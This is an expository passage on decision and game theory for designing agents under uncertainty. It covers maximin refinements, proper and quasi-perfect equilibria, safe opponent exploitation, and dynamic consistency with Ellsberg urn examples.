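Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, prove that the protective criterion is equivalent to a rule that Behringer had called "no reason for regret". Under that rule, B-take is better than C because B-take gets 3 and C gets 1 when both replies are hostile, and wherever C does better, B-take still gets at least 3, which is more than that 1. Minimax regret, by contrast, selects C because it depends on the size of the shortfall.

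Leximin makes finer distinctions than the protective criterion. Fortemps and Pirlot compare two assignments of five tasks to five workers, one giving the workers satisfaction levels of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and the other 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The protective criterion ranks them equally, because they differ only for the third and fifth workers, and the lower level for that pair is 0.6 in both assignments. Leximin sorts each list from lowest to highest before comparing them, and it prefers the second assignment because the sorted lists differ only in the last place, where the second has 0.8 and the first has 0.7.

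Leximin gets this extra precision from counting, so it depends on how finely the designer describes the environment. Suppose the environment chooses one reply before play. The first option gives 3 if the reply is hostile and 6 if it is lenient, and the second gives 6 if it is hostile and 3 if it is lenient. Leximin ranks them equally. If the model distinguishes two lenient replies with the same consequences, the lists become 3, 6, 6 and 3, 3, 6, and leximin prefers the first option. The protective criterion still ranks them equally. Mosquera and colleagues note that leximin fails the requirement that duplicating a state should change nothing, and they do not list this failure for the protective criterion.

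Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen prove in *Protective Behavior in Games* (1996) that counting does not affect the final choice if players can randomize and care about expected payoffs. When two strategies tie under the protective criterion but do badly against different replies, a mixture of the two does better than either by that criterion, so neither is optimal. Randomizing does not help in this way here, because the guaranteed value is the worst single outcome.

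Although all these rules select B-take in the three-option game, they differ in how they treat outcomes above the guaranteed value. Suppose the environment chooses one of 100 replies before play. A steady option yields 3 after the first reply and 6 after any other. A long shot yields 3 after any of the first 99 replies and 10 after the last. With tiers at 3, 6 and 10, the adaptive rule selects the long shot. Leximin and the protective criterion select the steady option. If the environment can choose separate replies to the two options, the protective criterion ranks the options equally, because either one could end with 3 while the other ends with more.

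### Should the guarantee always come first?

There is little reason to object to using the upside to break a tie, as between A and B-take. The dispute is about accepting a lower guarantee for a better chance.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, shows that no compromise is possible if only the order of the outcomes has meaning. Suppose there are infinitely many levels of outcome, and a rule uses only the order of the outcomes, ranks all options without cycles, treats all states alike, never selects a dominated option, and ignores states in which all options do equally well. The rule must then be either leximin or its mirror image, which compares the best outcomes first. If it ever selects an option with a lower best outcome over one with a higher best outcome, it must be leximin.

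Maskin's theorem supports giving guaranteed value absolute priority when designers can say that 6 is better than 3 but not how much better. Many designers can also judge the sizes of the differences. For example, a designer might accept a guarantee of 2.99 instead of 3 for a chance of a million, but refuse a guarantee of 1 instead of 3 for a chance of 10. The theorem does not apply to designers who make such judgments.

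Giving the guarantee absolute priority also makes the choice depend on tiny changes in the payoffs. If B-take's hostile outcome is 2.9, 2.99 or 2.999, every guarantee-first rule selects A and gives up the chance of 6. When the outcome reaches exactly 3, leximin and the protective criterion switch to B-take. Mosquera and colleagues list both rules as failing continuity, the requirement that rules out such a reversal. Plain maximin satisfies continuity, but only because it ranks A and B-take equally when the outcome is 3.

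Under a guarantee-first rule, the upside matters only when guarantees are exactly equal. Such ties are common when a goal has few possible values, such as the number of clean rooms, but rare when the value is finely measured, such as travel time. When ties are rare, the rule selects almost the same strategies as plain maximin and is just as open to Harsanyi's objection.

Coarser tiers let the rule give up a limited amount of guaranteed value for a better chance. Suppose C's hostile outcome were 2.99 and the tiers were "at least 2.5", "at least 6" and "10". A, B-take and C would all guarantee the first tier, and the adaptive rule would select C because it alone leaves 10 possible. With the original hostile outcome of 1, C fails the first tier and the rule still excludes it. By placing the boundary at 2.5, the designer limits how much guaranteed value the rule can give up. A promise to a customer,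 as in the earlier example, sets a boundary of this kind. The rule's choice can still change suddenly at the boundary, but the designer chose that level for a reason.

Above that minimum, the best possible outcome is a poor basis for choosing if the designer knows anything about how likely it is. C does better than B-take on average only if a lenient reply has a probability above 1/3, but the adaptive rule would select the 2.99 version of C even if lenient replies were very rare. A designer with reliable frequencies should use the mixed rule from the previous section.

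Knowing the opponent's goals can sometimes raise the value the agent can guarantee. In another example from Brenguier and colleagues, the agent can guarantee only 1 against an arbitrary opponent. At one position, the opponent can guarantee itself 2 by staying on a cycle that also gives the agent 2. If it leaves, it can guarantee itself only 0. An opponent that avoids dominated strategies will not leave, so the agent can guarantee 2 against every such opponent. The agent gives up nothing by moving to that position, because the move also guarantees 1 against any other opponent.

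## What refinements gain when the opponent makes mistakes

In a zero-sum version of the three-option game, a lenient reply to B is a mistake. A defender of plain maximin can say that A, B-keep and B-take all guarantee 3 against every opponent, so the choice among them doesn't matter. Critics answer that real opponents make mistakes, and that choosing well among maximin strategies exploits those mistakes without lowering the guarantee. Game theorists call a rule for making this choice a refinement.

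A maximin strategy can fail to profit from an opponent's mistakes in two ways. B-keep doesn't exploit a mistake that the opponent has already made, and A ends the play before the opponent can make one. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, illustrate both faults with games about as small as this one. They warn that the standard method for computing maximin strategies in games with hidden information can return a strategy with either fault. The method looks for any strategy that secures the value of the game, without favoring one that sometimes earns more.

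### Trembling hands

Selten's trembling hand models the opponent's slips as well as the agent's. At each decision, every player must give every available move at least a small probability ε. Selten called a strategy perfect if it is the limit of strategies that are optimal under this restriction as ε shrinks towards 0.

Suppose first that only the environment makes mistakes, replying leniently with probability ε. By the expected values from the earlier section, B-take is then the best choice for every ε between 0 and 1/3, however small. Above 1/3, C is better on average. But refinements are meant for rare mistakes, and in zero-sum games they always select a maximin strategy, so a designer who expects the opponent to err 40 percent of the time needs to maximize expected value instead.

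If the agent can also slip, the value of B in this game falls only slightly, from 3 + 3ε to 3 + 3ε − 3ε², because the agent sometimes keeps 3 by accident after a lenient reply. In other games, the agent's slips can change the choice. Suppose the agent must also move after B and a hostile reply, and can either collect 3 or lose 3. With slips on both sides, B is worth 3 − 3ε + 3ε², which is less than the 3 from A. Selten's rule then selects A, although a strategy that plays B and then makes the right moves dominates it.

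That advice would suit a player prone to slips, but a program carries out its chosen moves exactly. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, avoids the problem by allowing for the opponent's future mistakes but not the player's own, as *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) explains. In the modified game it selects B, because B is worth 3 + 3ε to an agent that will make no further mistakes. A quasi-perfect equilibrium never includes a dominated strategy. Farina (2021), in *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements*, quotes the game theorist Jean-François Mertens, who considered quasi-perfection far superior to perfection and found the names ironic for that reason.

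### Dresher's procedure

Melvin Dresher proposed a different method in a 1961 textbook. It applies maximin a second time, but only to the opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen (2006), in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, describe the steps for a game given as a payoff table, in which players may randomize:

1. Find all the player's optimal strategies and the value of the game.
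2. If they all do equally well against each of the opponent's strategies, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep only the opponent's mistakes, meaning the strategies against which some optimal strategy earns more than the value.
4. Among the optimal strategies, find those with the best worst-case result against these mistakes. Treat this as a new game and return to step 2.

In the three-option game, the optimal strategies are A, B-keep, B-take and mixtures of them, and the value is 3. The mistakes are the two environment strategies that are lenient after B, since B-take earns 6 against them. Being lenient only after C does not count as a mistake, because no optimal strategy chooses C. A and B-keep guarantee 3 against the two mistakes, while B-take guarantees 6, so the procedure selects B-take and stops.

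Van Damme proved that if both players choose their strategies in this way, the result is a proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978. Proper equilibrium assumes that players make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. If one strategy is a worse reply than another, its probability is at most a small number ε times the other's. For payoff tables, the procedure also gives the same strategies as the protective criterion from the previous section if players can randomize.

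Dresher's version lists every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and there can be exponentially many. Miltersen and Sørensen instead describe the set by linear inequalities and solve at most two linear programs for each of the opponent's strategies. Their method takes polynomial time in the size of the table. But the table for a game tree can be exponentially larger than the tree, so in 2007 they gave a second algorithm that works directly on the tree.

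### Choosing which mistake to invite

Proper equilibrium matters even when both players see every move. In a game that Miltersen and Sørensen call "Up or Down?", the agent chooses between two positions, "up" and "down", and the opponent then moves. Both positions are worth 0 if the opponent plays correctly. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 1 after "up" and 2 after "down".

Neither option dominates the other, and if the opponent makes a mistake equally often after both, the agent should go down. The proper strategy is to go up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, because an opponent with limited time can train to avoid one of the two mistakes. If the agent always went down, the opponent would train for that position and the agent would gain nothing. If the agent goes up with probability u, the two mistakes are worth u and 2(1 − u) on average. The smaller of these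 is highest when they are equal, at u = 2/3.

Backward induction can find such strategies in time proportional to the size of the tree. It gives each position its usual value and an optimistic estimate of what the agent can expect if the opponent makes a small mistake. On its turn, the agent considers only moves that keep the value and could bring a gain, and chooses each with a probability inversely proportional to its gain. For example, two moves with gains of 1 and 2 get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In the three-option game, A offers no gain and C does not keep the value, so the agent always chooses B. In tic-tac-toe, the first player opens in the middle square with probability 1/13.

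These probabilities depend on what causes the mistakes. An expert chess player may well study the positions that an opponent favours, and Miltersen and Sørensen compare their argument to the advice that experts should vary their openings. A cat or a faulty machine does not prepare in this way, so a designer whose environment represents accidents has no reason to go up two times in three, and should go down if accidents are equally likely in both positions.

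The procedure also needs a finite game tree, so the household game needs a deadline here too.

### Gifts and hidden information

When some moves are hidden, a player may have trouble working out how to exploit a mistake. Farina's lecture notes illustrate this with a game from earlier work by Miltersen and Sørensen. One player can either quit or offer $1,000 to an opponent who correctly guesses whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. A perfect player quits, so any plan for guessing is a maximin strategy for the opponent. If the first player makes the offer anyway, guessing "not the ace of spades" earns about $981 on average, compared with about $19 for guessing "the ace of spades".

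Dominance rules out the bad guess, but it no longer does so if we add one move to the game. Suppose the person who made the offer can choose to pay even after a wrong guess. One possible opponent pays for a wrong guess only if it was "the ace of spades". The bad guess always earns $1,000 against that opponent, so it is no longer dominated. A quasi-perfect strategy still avoids it, because the extra payment would require another rare mistake. Dominance has the same weakness when all moves are visible, as the example with two vacuums showed.

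Quasi-perfection can also fail. In ordinary matching pennies, Bob hides a penny heads or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. In Miltersen and Sørensen's Christmas version, Bob may also openly give Alice a second penny after hiding the first. Alice can guarantee half a penny on average by guessing at random, and Bob should never give her the second penny.

Gambit, a widely used program for solving games, found a strategy in which Alice guesses at random if there is no gift, but always guesses heads after a gift. This is a maximin strategy, because a gift already brings her more than half a penny. But if Bob has hidden the penny tails up, she gets only the gift. She would have averaged one and a half pennies by guessing at random, whichever way the penny lay.

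None of the usual requirements excludes Gambit's strategy:

- Subgame perfection does not apply after the gift. A subgame has to begin at a position that the player to move can identify, and Alice does not know which way up the penny is.
- Dominance permits it because always guessing heads is best against a Bob who gives the gift only when the penny is heads up.
- Quasi-perfection permits it because, if Bob is equally likely to slip with heads and with tails, every guess averages one and a half pennies.

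Dresher's procedure does exclude it. Bob's mistakes are the strategies that give the gift. If Alice guesses heads with probability g after a gift, she averages 1 + g when the penny is heads up and 2 − g when it is tails up. The smaller of these averages is highest at g = 1/2. In effect, Alice assumes that Bob will still hide the other penny well after making the mistake of giving one away.

A context-aware strategy, which maximizes Alice's guarantee given what she has observed, also works in this example. But when cards are hidden, as in Ponssard's poker game, using such a strategy can lower the original guarantee. This can't happen when all moves are visible. The Christmas problem also disappears in that case, because Alice would see the penny and a context-aware strategy would win both.

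Researchers can now compute most of these refinements efficiently for zero-sum games. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adds a variant of proper equilibrium that compares how much mistakes reduce a player's payoff at each decision rather than across complete plans. The variant refines Selten's perfect equilibrium and has some of the same problems with dominated strategies.

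### Tests against imperfect opponents

A refinement is useful in practice only if opponents make mistakes that it can exploit. In *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý (2014) tested this with a small poker game, a bidding card game called Goofspiel and randomly generated games. The opponents were strategies from two learning algorithms stopped early, and a model of human error in which worse mistakes are less frequent. For each opponent, they also computed the best and worst results that any maximin strategy could achieve.

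The gap between the best and worst results was substantial, so the choice among maximin strategies mattered. Undominated, quasi-perfect and proper strategies all came close to the best result in most cases. In the poker game, where each player starts by betting 1, the three differed by at most 0.03, and by less than 0.01 against the two learning algorithms. Čermák and colleagues conclude that undominated strategies are often good enough, since they are much easier to compute.

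In random games where the players could observe nothing about each other's moves, all maximin strategies did equally well. In Goofspiel, the refinements fell further short of the best result against an opponent that used the right moves in the wrong proportions. Refinements built around occasional wrong moves are not designed for that error.

The comparison covers only strategies that keep the full guarantee. A strategy close to the best of these can still earn far less than one that accepts some risk. For example, B-take earns far less than C when lenient replies are common.

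Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, designed one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium for programs that play against fallible opponents. Only the opponent trembles, and it must play each sequence of n moves with probability at least εⁿ, so longer chains of mistakes may be rarer. The program finds its best strategy for a small ε and checks whether that strategy remains optimal as ε goes to 0. If not, it reduces ε and tries again.

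The requirement is εⁿ because a minimum of ε for every sequence can lead to absurd play, even when all moves are visible. In one of Farina and Sandholm's examples, a player can avoid a bad opening but must sometimes choose it because of the trembles. After that opening, the player may reach a choice between 1 and −2. Both continuations have the same minimum probability, so to keep the bad opening as rare as possible, the player must pick −2 half the time at that choice, however small ε becomes.

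In tests, making only one side tremble was roughly four to five times faster than two-sided quasi-perfection. The largest game was a simplified version of the last betting round of a hand from the match in which the program Libratus beat leading poker professionals. It has 21.6 million possible endings. The one-sided method solved it in about 20 minutes for one player and 10 for the other. Two-sided quasi-perfection worked for only one of the players, and Selten's perfect equilibrium failed for both because of numerical errors.

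Farina and Sandholm then tested their strategies against opponents taken from 10,000 rounds of a learning algorithm, and compared the results with those of maximin strategies from two commercial solvers. The refined strategies usually earned more. The gain was at most about 1 percent of the game's value in Goofspiel, but reached several hundred percent for one player in the poker endgame. These percentages are hard to compare, because even a small gain is a large percentage of a value close to 0. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the unrefined strategies sometimes did better, because a solver can return a good strategy by chance.

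The gain does not weaken the guarantee, but computing the refined strategies took 10 to 100 times as long as computing unrefined ones. Farina and Sandholm call their experiments a first smoke test and warn that the results do not prove an advantage against human opponents.

More recent work suggests that refinements can also help against a perfect opponent when a program cannot solve the whole game in advance. Poker programs often start with a rough strategy, called a blueprint, and improve the part of the game they have reached. To do this safely, they solve a modified version of that part, which allows for any way the opponent might have played earlier. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that strategies with the same value in the modified game can perform very differently in the full game.

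One example from Kubíček and colleagues is a form of matching pennies in which the guesser may also forfeit and lose 1. The blueprint forfeits half the time. In one common form of the modified game, the opponent can either play on or accept the result it could already get against the blueprint. Any strategy that gives the opponent no reason to play on counts as optimal, including the blueprint, so the solver may keep forfeiting. Kubíček and colleagues require the opponent to play on with a small probability, so the solver gains by improving its play there.

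The test used 45 blueprints in each of three games, 25 from unfinished training runs and 20 chosen at random. It measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent gains beyond the value of the game. The refined solutions were never more exploitable than the unrefined ones, and were sometimes less than half as exploitable.

All three sets of experiments used games with hidden information, so they do not measure how much a refinement would gain in games on traces. Kubíček and colleagues' improvement depends on hidden information, because a program that sees every move can search forward from the current position. Farina and Sandholm note that when all moves are visible, subgame perfection easily prevents a player from ignoring the opponent's past mistakes. It does not exclude A, which avoids future ones. To exclude A, the designer needs dominance or another way to break ties between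 equal guarantees, and both are much easier to compute when all moves are visible than the refinements for hidden information.

### Risking what the opponent has given away

All these refinements guarantee the maximin value in every play, but an agent that plays repeatedly can also use the surplus from an opponent's mistake to take a risk in a later round. Suppose the agent plays the three-option game many times and wants to guarantee an average of 3. If it begins with B-take and the environment replies leniently, it gets 6, which is 3 more than it needs for one round. In the next round it can choose C, whose worst outcome is 2 below the maximin value. Even if the environment is then hostile, the total after two rounds is 7, above the required 6.

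*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015; first presented in 2012) developed algorithms of this kind. Earlier work had conjectured that a player could not exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm identified the "gift" strategies that make safe exploitation possible, and kept a running count, k, of what the opponent had given away. In each round, the agent may use any strategy whose guarantee is at most k below the value. In the example, k is 3 after the lenient reply and 1 after the hostile reply to C, so the agent cannot then play C again until it receives another gift.

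This limits what an opponent can gain by pretending to be weak. The earlier adversary, which is lenient only until the agent switches to C, loses by its deception here. It gives up 3 with its lenient reply to B and later recovers only 2 with its hostile reply to C.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their algorithms on Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Algorithms that risked accumulated gifts earned significantly more than one that chose the best maximin strategy against its opponent. Against strong opponents that adapted during the match, the safe algorithms also did better than one that tried to exploit them without restriction.

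The count has to measure mistakes rather than luck. A poker player who wins with good cards hasn't necessarily received a gift. If the opponent folds without showing a hand, the player may never learn whether the fold was a mistake. In a game without chance where all moves are visible, the agent can identify the gift directly from the result.

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no gifts. Choosing each move with probability 1/3 earns 0 on average against every opponent, so an agent that plays this way never accumulates winnings that it could risk later. To exploit a predictable opponent, it has to accept some possible loss first. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows how to combine maximin play with a learning algorithm so that the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the match lasts, while the gains from an exploitable opponent can keep growing.

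Two papers let the designer set an explicit limit on the risk. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), the agent starts with a strategy that guarantees some value v and uses only strategies that guarantee at least v − ρ, where ρ is a chosen safety budget. This limit applies even to moves made only to learn about the opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) computes the worst case of each candidate strategy over the full game before using it. A positive budget lowers the guarantee unless the opponent's past gifts cover it.

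The same idea works within a single play. When all moves are visible, the agent may use any continuation that guarantees at least the original value, without estimating how the opponent thinks. In the earlier variant where the agent can gamble after a lenient reply to B, safe exploitation allows the gamble that the context-aware rule forbids, because the agent risks only what it has gained above 3.

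## Judging a strategy at the start or at every step

A designer who ranks whole strategies only before play can allow the gamble after a lenient reply to B, but one who ranks the continuations again after each history must forbid it.

Decision theorists discuss such disagreements under the name dynamic consistency. A rule is dynamically consistent if every plan that is best at the start is still best when the time comes to carry out its later steps. Expected value is dynamically consistent when the designer assigns a single probability to every environment move. A strategy's expected value is then the average of its expected values after each possible move, so switching to a better continuation after any history with positive probability would raise the total. A strategy that is best at the start therefore has no better continuation after any such history.

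### Worst cases and dominance

Maximin is consistent only in a weaker sense. B-keep is optimal at the start but not after a lenient reply. However, by the earlier argument about minimums, continuations that are best after every environment move are also best before it. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, call this second property weak time consistency. Full time consistency requires the same strategies to be optimal before and after an observation.

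The weak version is enough to make recomputing safe. An agent that recomputes its maximin strategy after each environment move may replace its old strategy, but only with one whose guarantee is at least as good. If the play ends, the agent gets at least the value it could guarantee at the start.

Recomputing is riskier under dominance. An undominated strategy stays undominated after every history it can reach, because a continuation that dominated the old one would improve the whole strategy. But in Brenguier and colleagues' example, an agent that has given up a guaranteed 5 must later take the bold branch to keep its whole strategy undominated. If it chooses afresh at the fork, it may take the cautious branch instead. Each choice is part of a strategy that is undominated when the agent makes it, but the two choices together form a dominated strategy.

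This conflict cannot arise for goals that are either met or missed. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) describes the test for best-effort strategies as local, so the agent does not need to remember what it gave up. The only guarantee it could give up is certain success, and no later gamble could justify giving that up, because no outcome is better than success.

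### Regret about options that are gone

An agent that minimizes regret can change its mind without learning anything. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, give the example of a student who has two days to study for an exam that may be easy or hard. They use variables for the payoffs, and the numbers here satisfy their conditions. The student gets 3 for playing on the first day and 2 for playing on the second. If the exam is hard, the student gets 6 for studying on both days and loses 3 for never studying.

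| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Play on both days | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Under minimax regret, the student plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, it is too late to study on both days. If the student compares only the two remaining plans, studying has a regret of 2, because the exam may be easy, and playing has a regret of 1, because it may be hard. So the student plays again. Halpern and Leung offer this as an explanation of procrastination.

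If the student still counts the lost chance of earning 6, the regrets remain 3 for studying and 4 for playing, and the student keeps to the plan. Halpern and Leung prove that this works whenever the agent learns nothing new, because the regrets do not change and a plan with the lowest regret among all options still has the lowest among those that are left.

Ignoring lost options can't work in every problem. If studying on both days had never been possible, playing on both days would be the best plan from the start, with a regret of 1 against 2. The second day's choices and payoffs are the same in both versions, so a student who considers only those choices and payoffs must act the same way in both and abandon the best plan in one.

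Filiot and colleagues' algorithm counts lost options by recording the best value the agent passed up. Once the agent counts these options, each pair of agent and environment strategies has a fixed regret, and minimax regret is weakly consistent for the same reason as maximin.

But full consistency can fail again when the agent learns something and its beliefs involve several probability distributions. In another version of the exam problem, Halpern and Leung's student plans to study on the second day, but after learning whether the exam will be hard or easy, prefers to play in either case. Maximin over sets of probabilities has the same problem.

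### An urn with 90 balls

When the exact probabilities are unknown, a designer can still apply maximin by listing every probability distribution P that seems possible and ranking a strategy σ by

the minimum of E_P(σ) over all P in the list,

where E_P(σ) is its expected value under P. This is the worst average rather than the worst single outcome.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, show how this rule can conflict with itself, using an urn from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiments. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Suppose the designer thinks between 15 and 45 are blue. The environment draws a ball and reveals only whether it is green. If it is green, the agent gets 1 whatever it does. If not, the agent names red or blue, and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

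| Worst expected value | Name red | Name blue |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After "not green" | 2/5 | 1/3 |

At the start, the plan of naming blue wins on every ball that is not red. There are exactly 60 of these, so the plan wins with probability 2/3 in every possible urn. The plan of naming red wins on red and green balls, and there may be only 30 + 15 = 45 of them.

After "not green", the worst urn for red has 45 blue balls, so 30 of the 75 remaining balls are red. The worst urn for blue has 15 blue balls, so 15 of the 45 remaining balls are blue. Red now has the better worst case, so following the rule means breaking the plan.

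At the start, the plan to name blue is hedged, because if the urn has few blue balls, it has many green ones, and the two effects cancel out. Once the agent knows that the ball is not green, the green balls no longer offset a shortage of blue ones. Yet the agent could have foreseen this, since its choice mattered only if the ball was not green.

### A condition that removes the conflict

Epstein and Schneider identify the sets of distributions for which this conflict does not occur, and call them rectangular. In a rectangular set, the designer can combine any permitted probability for the next observation with any permitted probabilities for what follows it, even if the two come from different distributions. Backward induction then works as usual. At each environment move,

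v(h) = the minimum, over the permitted probabilities for that move, of the average of v over the histories it leads to.

Under their other axioms, maximin over a set of distributions is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

The set for the urn is not rectangular, because 15 green balls always go with 45 blue ones. To make it rectangular, the designer has to allow the probability of green to vary between 1/6 and 1/2, and the probability of blue after "not green" to vary separately between 1/3 and 3/5. The worst case for naming blue then combines the lowest value of each:

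1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9.

The worst case for naming red is still 1/2, so red is now best both at the start and after "not green".

Enlarging the set makes the rule consistent, but it changes the choice at the start. The value of 4/9 comes from an urn with 15 green, 25 blue and 50 red balls, although the designer knows that only 30 are red. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the distributions that a person thinks possible from the set that represents the person's preferences, which also reflects reasoning by backward induction. They accept that the enlarged set reverses an intuitive ranking here and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. A designer who uses the enlarged set rejects a plan that wins with probability 2/3 in every possible urn for one that may win with probability 1/2.

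In many other problems, a rectangular set is the natural choice. One of Epstein and Schneider's examples is a number that goes up or down by 1 in every period. The probability of going up lies in a range around 1/2, and past moves do not narrow the range. If the designer gives each environment move its own range of probabilities in this way and allows every combination of values from those ranges, the set is rectangular.

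Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the environment revealed whether the ball was red, rather than whether it was green, the original beliefs about the urn would be rectangular and the conflict would not arise.

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard monotonicity assumption, a person who evaluates step by step must be equally averse to unknown probabilities however well off they are.

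### When the adversary chooses

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining an adversarial bookie who picks the distribution from the designer's set. In one game, the bookie picks it before the observation. In the other, the bookie sees the observation first and then picks any distribution compatible with it.

In the first game of the urn problem, the bookie has to fill the urn before the draw. An urn with few blue balls then has many green ones, which help the agent, so naming blue is right both before and after the agent hears "not green". In the second game, the bookie chooses the mixture after the announcement, when green balls can no longer help the agent, so naming red is better than naming blue. An agent that plans to name blue but switches to red after the announcement has planned for the first game and then acted as if it were in the second. If the agent in the second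 game can toss a coin after the bookie has chosen, naming a color at random is better than always naming red and wins with probability 1/2.

In the second game, information can make the agent worse off. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, the agent has to predict a variable that is 1 with probability 2/3. It first sees a signal but doesn't know how the signal relates to the variable. Before the signal, the best plan is to ignore it and predict 1, which is right two times in three. After either signal, the variable could have any probability of being 1, so the safest choice is to predict by tossing a fair coin, which is right half the time. The bookie also sees the signal and gains more from it than the agent does.

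Most designers don't face a bookie, but they can still ask when the environment settles the unknown probabilities. If a factory fault gives the robot's vacuum a fixed but unknown failure rate, early results are evidence about later ones, as in the first game. If someone can tamper with the vacuum before every use, early successes don't guarantee later ones, and the designer should prepare for the second game.

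Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, any choice that is optimal after the observation is also optimal before it. The converse holds if every distribution gives every possible observation a positive probability. (Their theorem covers a single observation, whereas Epstein and Schneider's covers any finite number.) Ordinary maximin uses a plain list of possible environment moves, which corresponds to a set of distributions that each make one course of events certain. That set is rectangular, but each distribution gives probability 0 to observations outside its own course of events, so only weak consistency follows.

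Without a rectangular set, the agent may have no simple way of updating that keeps it to its original plan. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that hides a goat. The contestant can then switch to the other closed door. Grünwald and Halpern add a small cost ε for switching, and assume nothing about which door the host opens when both hide goats. Before the host acts, the best plan is to always switch. But a contestant who updates in the ordinary way and then applies maximin switches with probability 1/(2 + ε), a little under half, and one who ignores the host's action doesn't switch at all.

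### Looking only forward or keeping to the plan

Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes that are still possible should affect a choice. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes the dispute as a choice of two properties from three: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and freedom to hold any attitude towards unknown probabilities. Epstein and Schneider restrict the third, while others give up one of the first two.

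Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, give up consequentialism. They compare two versions of an urn problem. With the numbers used here, a green ball pays 1 in one version and 0 in the other. When it pays 0, naming red is worth 1/3 at the start and naming blue guarantees only 1/6, so the best plan is to name red. After "not green", both versions offer the same choice, so an agent that looks only forward has to choose the same way in both and can't follow the best plan in each.

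They therefore let the updated beliefs depend on the plan. If the agent plans to name blue and hears "not green", it keeps only the urns with at least 30 blue balls. Blue then wins with probability at least 1/2 and remains the better choice. If the agent plans to name red, it keeps the urns with at most 30 blue balls.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. They also show that an agent of this kind lets sunk costs affect its decisions. In a version of their example for this urn, green pays 1 if the agent has paid a fee of 0.2 before the draw, and 0 otherwise. The best plan is to pay the fee and name blue, which is worth 2/3 − 0.2, or about 0.47. An agent that hasn't paid should name red. After "not green", the fee can no longer affect any payoff, yet the color the agent names still depends on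 whether it paid.

A defender can reply that the fee and the choice of blue belong to a single bet on 60 balls. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that matters after one half of the bet has failed. For repeated play, the defender has the better case, because the designer's results will depend on all the draws, including the green ones. Over 900 draws from the same urn, with each ball put back, the original plan to name blue wins about 600 times, while naming red wins between about 450 and 750 times, depending on the urn.

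Siniscalchi prefers to keep consequentialism and give up dynamic consistency. An agent that expects to change its mind can allow for this by choosing, in the economist Robert Strotz's words, the best plan "among those [s]he will actually follow". In the urn problem, suppose the agent may either name a color before the draw or wait to hear whether the ball is green. If it waits, it will name red, so waiting is worth 1/2 when judged from the start. Naming blue immediately is worth 2/3, so the agent does that and refuses free information.

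Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this absurd. Siniscalchi answers that the agent avoids the information only because hearing it would make the agent break its plan. If the agent could commit to any plan, information could never hurt it, because it could commit to ignoring the information. The same foresight doesn't help the student, who knows that the second day will bring more play but still has to choose between studying on both days, with a regret of 5, and playing on both, with a regret of 4.

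Hill (2020) rejects the dilemma and argues that theorists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly. In Hill's view, a better version removes the conflict.

Experiments have tested whether people stick to their plans, though the results can't settle whether they should. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues asked subjects to choose before and after a signal about a three-color urn. Most of those who disliked unknown probabilities considered only what could still happen and broke their plans. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, also found that subjects' choices fit consequentialism more often than dynamic consistency.

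A designer has an advantage over these subjects because a program can carry out a fixed strategy without reconsidering it. The designer can write "name blue" into the program instead of refusing information or adjusting anyone's beliefs. A program that recomputes its strategy during play loses this advantage. It can recompute safely from the current position if it uses ordinary maximin or a rectangular set. Under minimax regret or dominance, it also has to remember the options it gave up earlier.
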